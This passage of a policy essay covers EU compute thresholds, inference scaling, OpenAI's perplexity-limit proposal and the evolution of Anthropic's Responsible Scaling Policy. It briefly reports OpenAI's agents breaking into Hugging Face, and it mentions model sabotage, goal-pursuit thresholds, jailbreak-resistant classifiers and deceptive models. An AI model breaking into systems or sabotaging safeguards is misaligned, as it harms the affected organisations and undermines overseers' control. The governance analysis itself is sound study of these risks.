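Critics of the early start can point out that the Commission designed the law for the wrong kind of AI. Legislators then spent much of 2023 correcting it, and some companies' duties will take effect more than seven years after the proposal. The postponement also penalised firms that prepared on time, since they paid for work that slower competitors could put off for another 16 months. By the logic of Pindyck's models, a company that expects another postponement should wait before spending money it can't recover, even if it intends to obey the law.

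The evidence on compliance costs is thin. In 2021 the Commission forecast that an average high-risk system, priced at about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission estimated that the Omnibus would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million, but this is the effect of the amendments, not the cost of the Act. It did not carry out a full impact assessment. The preamble to the final law describes the burden as "heavier than expected" without giving a figure.

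Defenders of the early start can reply that Parliament was already considering a bill when ChatGPT appeared. The Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force. If the Commission had started from nothing in December 2022 and worked at the same pace, the law would have arrived in April 2026, 20 months later than it did. It might also never have passed. The Commission proposed a separate law on liability for harm caused by AI in September 2022. In February 2025, as political priorities shifted towards competitiveness, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A bill on general-purpose models could easily have failed in the same way. The Omnibus does show that the EU can pass an AI law in eight months, but that law mainly relaxed duties, as companies had asked.

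The 2023 revision was also easy to make because no company yet had to comply with the Act. It took mainly the negotiators' time, whereas the NRC had to adapt rules around which an industry had built its plants. A bill still under negotiation is probably the easiest kind of legal commitment to change. Amending a law gets harder once companies have hired staff and designed products to fit it, so the disputes over testing and internal use will be more difficult to settle that way than the question of purpose was.

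Nobody has measured how much harm the Act has averted. The high-risk duties have never applied to anyone. The first bans have applied since February 2025 and may have deterred some systems, but nobody has counted how many. The general-purpose chapter has so far produced documents, signatures and requests for information. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers. 高 reports criticism from Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, that the EU learned of the break-in from "a company blog post". In the terms of the worked example, the interim benefit is still unproven, and the case for having started in 2021 rests mostly on the chance that the window would have closed if the EU had waited.

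## Training-compute thresholds after the turn to reasoning models

When EU legislators stopped sorting general-purpose models by purpose, they chose training compute as the way to identify dangerous ones, as the White House had done a few weeks earlier. This corrected one assumption about AI but added another, that training compute indicates how dangerous a model is. Within a year OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering and tends to do better the longer it works. A law that counts only training operations leaves out that extra computation. CERRE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, describes the thresholds as a significant shift away from the technologically neutral definitions on which the Commission first based the AI Act.

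### Why lawmakers counted operations

Anyone who knows the size of a language model and of its training data can estimate its training compute. For each token (a word or piece of a word), training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI gives the same figure.

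Developers also know the total in advance because they have to plan a training run and set aside the compute for it, according to a recital in the AI Act quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Regulators can therefore expect to hear about a model before it is finished, whereas nobody can test its capabilities until it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests can't cover every risk from an advanced system, and therefore favors compute as the main trigger.

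Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes two further attractions of compute thresholds. The largest training runs need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, which governments can track. Researchers had also found "scaling laws" for pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. More compute and data improved the predictions by a fairly regular amount, so officials could guess roughly how capable the next model would be, and the rules would fall on a few rich companies that could afford to comply.

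The specific numbers were less well justified. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that no research singles out 10^26 FLOP as the point where models become dangerous. Supporters of that figure meant it to roughly capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the American threshold was about five times GPT-4's training compute and the EU's was about half.

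| Rule | Training compute | Other test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | The Commission can also designate a model by its capabilities | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
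| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Fullest duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect January 2027 |

The executive order's main threshold may never have applied to a publicly known model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 10^26. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

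As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to train a model with any fixed number of operations. Legislators in California and New York included the tests of cost and revenue because they did not want to burden a small company that happened to train one large model. California's SB 53 also counts compute used in later stages of training, but not the compute the finished model uses when it answers. The EU's threshold doesn't count that either, and the executive order didn't, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*.

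### Ord's arithmetic

Toby Ord, whose advice on the timing of safety research came up in connection with MIRI, set out what that omission could mean. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from estimates of how far developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. Using ten times more inference compute on a task often improves performance as much as using about three to ten times more compute in pretraining. He takes a value near the middle of that range and writes it as a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

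effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, used 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) more inference compute than usual, it would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10^27, a hundred times the EU's threshold, yet the model would legally remain well under that threshold. Using 0.5 instead of 0.7, the low end of the range, gives 10^26 FLOP, and the high end gives 10^28. At 0.7, the model would need only about 27 times more inference compute to match one at the EU's threshold, and about 720 times more to match one at the American threshold.

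Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, give rates similar to Ord's. They estimate that using two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute reduces the training compute needed by about two orders of magnitude. In mathematics and coding, five to six extra orders of magnitude of inference compute reduce it by three or four. This agreement is weaker confirmation than a fully independent estimate would be, because Ord's range rests partly on earlier work by Villalobos.

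A developer can afford to multiply inference compute by 10,000 or more if it does so for only a few requests. If one request in a million gets 100,000 times the usual compute, the total bill rises by only about 10%. Developers can't be selective in this way with pretraining, since a larger model costs more to run on every task.

Ord's main caveat is that gains from inference can level off. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its normal compute might be unable to use most of it, and raising that ceiling takes research. The ceiling was already rising when he wrote, as OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. The gains are also largest where a solution is easy to check, as in much of mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

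The compute needed for inference also limits the danger. If a company needs 100 times more compute for each task, its chips can run only a hundredth as many tasks at once. A thief who stole the model, or a user who downloaded it, would need just as much compute per task. So models that fall below a training threshold because they rely on inference are most dangerous when used by organisations that own or rent a lot of hardware, and governments can find those organisations more easily than they can find every copy of a model.

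Developers can use inference during training as well as after release, and in that case a training-compute threshold may still work. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. A network that could choose moves without looking ahead played 25,000 games against itself, aided before each turn by a slow search through possible moves and replies. The search made it a much stronger player. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search would choose, so that it could play nearly as well without searching, and repeated the process. A law can count the compute used in such games if it defines training broadly enough. Ord has a separate worry that abilities might grow explosively if a developer applied this method to general reasoning.

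### Training and inference since 2025

Training compute continued to increase after GPT-4, although Ord thought pretraining might have stopped growing at about that model's scale. He wrote when the leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest pretraining runs. Epoch AI puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 20 times GPT-4, and by December 2026 EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* put leading models at roughly 10^27. Some of the growth went into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the stages after pretraining once took about 1% of training compute and that observers put the share at 10 to 20% by mid-2025.

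Google, the Chinese company DeepSeek and most other leading developers copied OpenAI's approach to reasoning models within months. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability, and the best score on it grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as it had before. The speedup began roughly when companies turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning, but the timing doesn't prove that this shift caused it, because spending on training was rising too.

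Developers kept scaling up training and added a second way to make models more capable. A training-compute threshold therefore still separates the largest models from the rest, but training compute no longer ranks the others well by ability. Caputo had warned of a worse outcome, in which the laws would become less effective just as new methods increased the risk, but the leading models of 2026 remain far above every threshold in the table.

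### Models on the wrong side of the line

The thresholds misclassify models in both directions. Some capable models fall below them. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini each probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train because they are small. Yet according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release. One reason is that reasoning models improve their answers by using more compute at inference, which training-compute thresholds don't count. Another is that a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten.

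ESM3, a specialised model that designs proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. That is about ten times the American order's lower threshold for biological data, so the model would have qualified under the order. The EU has no such threshold for biological data.

Many unremarkable models lie above the threshold. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models over 10^25. Epoch AI's public list has since reached 33, with another 22 that it could not rule out, but its latest entries date from mid-2025 and the true number is now higher. The list includes Inflection-2, from 2023, and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between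 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed even the American threshold of 10^26 by early 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

Each extra model takes up some of a regulator's attention. The European unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, by Stan's count. If it stayed that size, there would be three to eight models per staff member by 2028 under Kumar and Manning's forecast, most of them well behind the leading models.

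Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, had described this kind of failure in 2024 as the "governance misspecification problem". Legislators often can't write their actual goal into a rule, so they use a proxy that usually tracks it. If the drafting is careless or the technology changes, the proxy stops tracking the goal, and officials end up enforcing a rule that does little good or even some harm. Winter and Bullock borrowed the idea from AI research, and companies can game a threshold much as a learning system games its reward. Once 10^25 FLOP brings legal duties, a developer has an incentive to build the same model with 9 × 10^24.

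### The Commission's unused power

EU legislators expected the training-compute threshold to become outdated. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission can do so by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states in September on its plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Experts who had helped draft the code of practice also asked for one, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). In February 2026 an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.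 But Bertuzzi found that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and in September Ansari still listed 10^25 as the figure in force. By then the Commission had held the power to change the threshold for two years, and the compute used to train the largest models had grown severalfold.

One explanation is that businesses want stable rules. Another is that no single threshold would both exclude ordinary models and catch small reasoning models. Only two of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate exceed 10^26, so raising the threshold tenfold would have removed nearly all the ordinary ones. But it would probably also have removed o1, which Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built on a model of about GPT-4o's scale, or 3.8 × 10^25. Lowering the threshold to catch small reasoning models would bring in hundreds of harmless models.

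In the worked example, if amending the law costs nothing but has a 40% chance of never happening, the founders need an interim benefit of 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.6 to justify committing. That is the same benefit they would need if they were certain to rebuild the whole structure at full cost. The Commission has the revision procedure that NIH lacked in 1976, but not the fixed review dates of the ozone treaty. California's SB 53 takes a middle course. It requires a state department to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting in 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

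A threshold could also rise automatically as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a steady number that an office could plan for. But a rival's larger model could release a developer from its duties without making the developer's own model any safer, and developers could not know in advance when this would happen.

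### Counting inference, judging capability or regulating companies

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that laws also count inference compute. Ord sees a serious difficulty with this. A training threshold identifies dangerous models, but the amount of inference depends on how someone uses a model, so the same model could be below the threshold one day and above it the next. As a possible solution, he suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models that developers have trained to benefit from long reasoning. The test would still apply to the model rather than its use, but the rule would be more complicated and its boundary less definite.

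Ansari looks instead at ways to supervise inference, mostly at the companies that rent out computing. He rates 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement and finds that providers already sell or use the technical basis for 15 of them. The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates, and none would be adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording a training run does.

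Designating models by capability avoids relying on compute. Under the AI Act, the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk category based on its capabilities, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3 despite its modest training compute. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can likewise argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Assessing capabilities comes closest to what legislators cared about, but somebody has to examine each model, and Caputo expected the AI Office to rely on the compute figure because it had too few people to do this. Many dangerous properties are also hard to define, let alone measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers still disagree about what laboratory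 examples of deceptive models mean for ordinary use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a paper the Carnegie Endowment published, propose regulating companies instead. A law would apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or on compute, and would cover its conduct as a whole. It would reach small reasoning models, systems that combine several models, and matters that a threshold on a single model does not address, such as whether an employee could sabotage a safety system. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the law to cover five to ten American firms. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, so regulating companies would also keep the regulator's workload steadier than regulating models.

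Company spending is another proxy, and it will fail if somebody finds a cheap route to dangerous AI. But it assumes less than a compute threshold does, because it requires only that the most capable AI stays expensive to develop, whichever stage of training the money goes into. In the terms of the worked example, it lowers the refit cost. A well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything would meet a spending threshold but fall below the revenue thresholds in California and New York. Both states' laws also still apply only to developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP.

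Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that legislators can keep defining training compute. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run, or let a model go on learning after release. If an AI that the law covers discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, legislators have to decide whether the law covers the new model too. Different states could decide differently, and companies would have an incentive to arrange their training around whatever rule each state chose.

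Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these criticisms but deny that they are decisive. Pistillo and Villalobos call a threshold a simple and clean but imprecise way to make a first selection, and Ansari would keep it for that purpose. A first filter needs to be easy to apply and hard to dispute. It can be allowed to catch too many models if the next step is quick, but that step may not be quick for small developers. In November 2026 David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25, arguing that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than their smaller rivals. The defence also depends on somebody carrying out the second step for models that the filter misses. On the evidence so far, compute thresholds were a reasonable choice for 2023, but it was a mistake to leave them in place without a review date or enough staff to examine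 models below them.

### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different quantity, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set common safety limits. He thinks most other techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

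The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when their loss fell to about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1), from about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7) for GPT-3.5. Under the chief scientist's proposal, companies would agree on a first limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor their models to a stated standard. This is an if-then commitment with perplexity as the capability threshold. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, then called on 30 November for limits that rise only as safeguards improve.

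Perplexity avoids one weakness of compute as a measure for thresholds. A developer who finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the operations can stay under a compute threshold, but the model's perplexity will be as low as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who thought perplexity a much better measure than compute for this reason. Perplexity is also a serious candidate for the single measure of scale that Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limits require.

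But pretraining fixes the loss before reinforcement learning begins, so perplexity does not capture the change that weakened compute thresholds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company. He values loss as a research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but he doubts that it can serve as a limit by itself. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index he used, a difference that OpenAI produced after pretraining. A company that reached the limit could keep improving its models the same way, which Kaplan fears "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief).

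In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit. He compared downloadable reasoning models whose underlying models had the same perplexity. Their capabilities still rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies would put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict.

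Kaplan's other objection is that the companies measure their own models. OpenAI calculates its loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses its own, so a score of 0.8 at one company does not mean the same as 0.8 at the other. A shared public test would make the scores comparable, but its text could leak into training data and make every model look better than it is. With private tests, a company close to the limit could switch to code that is harder to predict, and its reported loss would rise without any change to the model. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, where they could notice such a switch. The Rupture Brief found no provision for outside checks in either of OpenAI's essays.

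## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Under OpenAI's perplexity proposal, rival companies would make an if-then commitment together. Anthropic had already tried making one alone. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, tied specific safeguards to levels of AI ability. It also implied that Anthropic would stop training or releasing models if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026 but still held back training twice before the end of the year.

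### The promise of 2023

Anthropic wrote the RSP to address dangers that did not yet exist. It could not know when a model would be able to help someone make a biological weapon, but it could say in advance what it would do then. When it announced the third version, Anthropic (2026) recalled that language models in 2023 were essentially chat interfaces, whereas they now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves.

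The policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons. It required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards.

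Anthropic described these two levels in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. This kept its options open, because safeguards specified in 2023 for models several generations away would probably have needed rewriting. But the promise to stop applied to the later levels too, so Anthropic had agreed to pause unless it met standards that nobody had written and that might prove impossible to meet.

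*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces an exception to the policy's restrictions through its successive versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation. Since several companies were building models of similar ability, this exception could have applied at almost any threshold.

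The exception was in a footnote, while the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers took the commitment as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who had developed the idea with METR in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. He says the main aims were to get companies to work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never one of them.

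### What the policy achieved

Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its newest model helping amateurs make weapons was low. It had not shown that the model could give such help. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block material that could help make such weapons.

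Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's restrictions. But much of the work fell to people outside research. Engineers had to run the classifiers cheaply in the company's products. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and check that partners offering the model on other platforms used the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, but a public goal backed by the company's leaders gave them a shared priority. Karnofsky is less sure that this kind of misuse deserved so much of their effort.

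The effect on security was more mixed. Staff put a lot of work into limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, which makes it harder to copy a model's weights unnoticed. Karnofsky worries that this came at the expense of many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 required stopping a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the policy so that the standard did not cover any sophisticated insiders. It explained that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The reasoning is plausible, but outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had corrected the standard or lowered it to pass.

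Anthropic also later disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers' coverage, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* indicates the scale. The interim benefit of ASL-3 was therefore smaller than the 2025 announcement suggested, though users outside the company did face stronger barriers than before.

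The policy's larger achievement may have been that others imitated it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all draw on the idea. They mostly borrow the duty to publish a framework and follow a process. Karnofsky concedes that no government has come close to requiring particular ambitious safeguards, or a pause when they are missing.

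### Thresholds that nobody could read

Anthropic had expected tests to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold and become dangerous. The company would then apply the safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to do the same.

By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing a test of knowledge does not show that an amateur with the model could make a pathogen in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a large trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the danger they guarded against was high.

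Anthropic could handle this uncertainty in its own safeguards by applying them as a precaution. But a company that says only that it can't rule out a danger has a weak case for asking others to bear large burdens. The RSP had assumed that evidence would be strong enough to justify worldwide action before the danger became serious, but such evidence may never arrive in time.

The problem at the higher levels was protecting model weights from theft. RAND, an American research organisation, grades this protection from SL1 to SL5. SL4 is meant to stop most operations by state-backed attackers, and SL5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Staff generally understood the old RSP to require protection from state-backed attackers at its next important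 thresholds, which the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to get such protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work so much that it would amount to a pause.

### When a commitment distorts its own trigger

Karnofsky's most damaging observation is that the people deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold were under enormous pressure to find that it lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on course to be good enough. They knew that deciding it had crossed the threshold could force Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued. He does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. His account supports the change he wanted, but it is unflattering to his employer, which makes it more credible.

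One threshold shows how much room the policy left for judgement. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own if that model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic 2026). To its credit, the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, though this precaution demanded much less of it than a pause would have.

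An if-then commitment matters for option value because it is a way of using information that has not yet arrived. In the models of Arrow, Fisher and Pindyck, that information comes from outside and the planner only observes it. But a company that tests its own models produces the information itself, and its commitment determines what it must give up if the results are bad.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model has a 40% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model causes a loss of 10 unless the company pauses, and any pause causes a loss of 4. Without evidence, the average loss is 4 whether the company always pauses or never does. With reliable tests, the company pauses only when the model is dangerous, so the average loss falls to 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and the tests are worth 2.4. If pressure leads evaluators to clear half of the dangerous models, the average loss rises to 0.2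 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 and the tests are worth only 1.2.

Suppose the company instead commits to a milder safeguard that costs 2 and prevents 7 of the 10 units of harm. If this removes the pressure and the evaluators catch every dangerous model, the average cost is 0.4 × (2 + 3) = 2.0. The weaker promise then does better than the stronger one, but only if the evaluators become honest. They may not, because a milder commitment still costs something and the company can have other reasons to prefer good news, such as a launch date or an upcoming share sale. The more direct remedy is to have someone outside the company interpret the test results.

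### Version 3.0

Anthropic used a single list of thresholds and safeguards in the old RSP to describe what would make AI safe, to direct its staff's work, and to judge its own risks. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates these purposes.

The policy divides safeguards into those Anthropic plans to apply whatever others do and those it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ greatly at the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest revision, recommends that a developer whose model reaches this threshold make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require about SL4. It also recommends that the developer be able to show that its own staff, including the chief executive, could not misuse the model. Anthropic's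 own plan for this threshold is to run research projects on security, keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour, test its models' alignment, and improve its search for jailbreaks. Anthropic could do all of this without reaching the level of safety it recommends.

Anthropic publishes its more detailed goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them ambitious but achievable, grades its own progress and does not treat them as hard commitments. Karnofsky compares this to a runner who does better by trying for a personal best than for a world record. Anthropic met two of the first goals by 2 April, less than six weeks after announcing them. But one was only to launch some research projects and the other was to write an internal report, so meeting them is little evidence that the roadmap is ambitious.

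Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the models it sells and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks, and Anthropic has to explain in it why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because competitors would create the same danger anyway, it has to say so and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. This arrangement is meant to let evaluators report a high risk without forcing a shutdown.

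Anthropic still promises to pause in two situations. It will delay a model capable of automating research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay such a model if all competitors that have one have shown strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Anthropic would lose relatively little by pausing in the first situation, and in the second its competitors have already made the sacrifices that caution requires. Neither situation covers the more likely case, in which several companies have similar capabilities and at least one is careless.

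### Whether a promise should bind

Williams and Freund write that their first reaction was rather negative, because they thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government action, whereas publishing a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and defends the release probably will not. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without adopting the reports and roadmaps meant to make up for them.

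Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the new policy. The existing ASL-3 safeguards remained, no other leading company published such systematic explanations of its decisions, and they had never thought a pause likely. They think it is better for a company to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise it would break. But the earlier policy started from strict safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if competitors did not match them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made more commitments that did not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap or a board vote before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

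Other critics reject the idea that a company should drop a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that a company whose model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way will change the threshold or otherwise ignore it. He would like companies to honour their thresholds even then. Thresholds are written down in advance because the company's judgement on the day might be poor, so a threshold that applies only when the company still agrees with it adds nothing to that judgement.

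This objection also shows a limit of the option-value argument. Keeping a choice open is valuable if the people who make it later want what the founders wanted. But the managers who decide in three years may have investors to satisfy and a competitor about to release a better model. Keeping the choice open then benefits them and may harm everyone else, as when OpenAI's managers kept the power to reassign the chips promised to the Superalignment team.

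Karnofsky replies that a rigid promise also prevents a company from doing the right thing when the people who wrote it have misjudged the future. Safety staff then spend their time, he says, on requirements they no longer believe in, and their colleagues start to resent safety work. He also denies that Anthropic can change the RSP whenever it likes, noting that he began pushing for Version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. He wants it to be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, without making every change hard. This aim is reasonable, but somebody has to judge the reasons, and under the RSP the chief executive proposes changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

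Outside review could address both sides' concerns, because reviewers would not suffer from a pause and could say whether a threshold had moved for good reasons. It has begun on a small scale with METR (2026), which reviewed the automated-research part of the first Risk Report and published its assessments of the original text and Anthropic's planned corrections. But Anthropic has to commission a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is past the threshold, so the pressure Karnofsky described could also delay the review meant to correct for it. He defends these limits by pointing out that few organisations have the expertise and are independent of Anthropic, and that Anthropic would find it hard to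 publicly answer an unfair reviewer with access to secrets.

### Technical change and competition

Many of Anthropic's changes to the RSP between 2023 and 2026 reflect changes in AI. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because the most accurate tests changed too often. It also decided that a model with an early form of the ability to copy itself and operate independently didn't need the stricter safeguards that the first version had required. Version 3.0 added a category for sabotage by AI that has extensive access to sensitive systems, a danger that hardly arose when models only answered questions. These revisions were fairly easy because the RSP named abilities rather than the methods that produced them. It used training compute to decide when to retest a model, but from the start it also required testing at regular intervals, so a model that improved in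 other ways would still be tested.

Anthropic dropped the pause promise for other reasons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which, if one company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the pace and the cautious one can no longer do research on the best models. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that had come to favour competitiveness over regulation. Neither reason depends on how anyone builds AI. Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by 2026 and that he was mainly correcting design flaws. He had doubted from the beginning that a company could protect its weights from states if powerful AI came soon, but assumed that it would find a solution later. So on one of the central points Anthropic was not responding to new information, because one of the idea's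 originators already thought the company might be unable to keep its promise when it made it.

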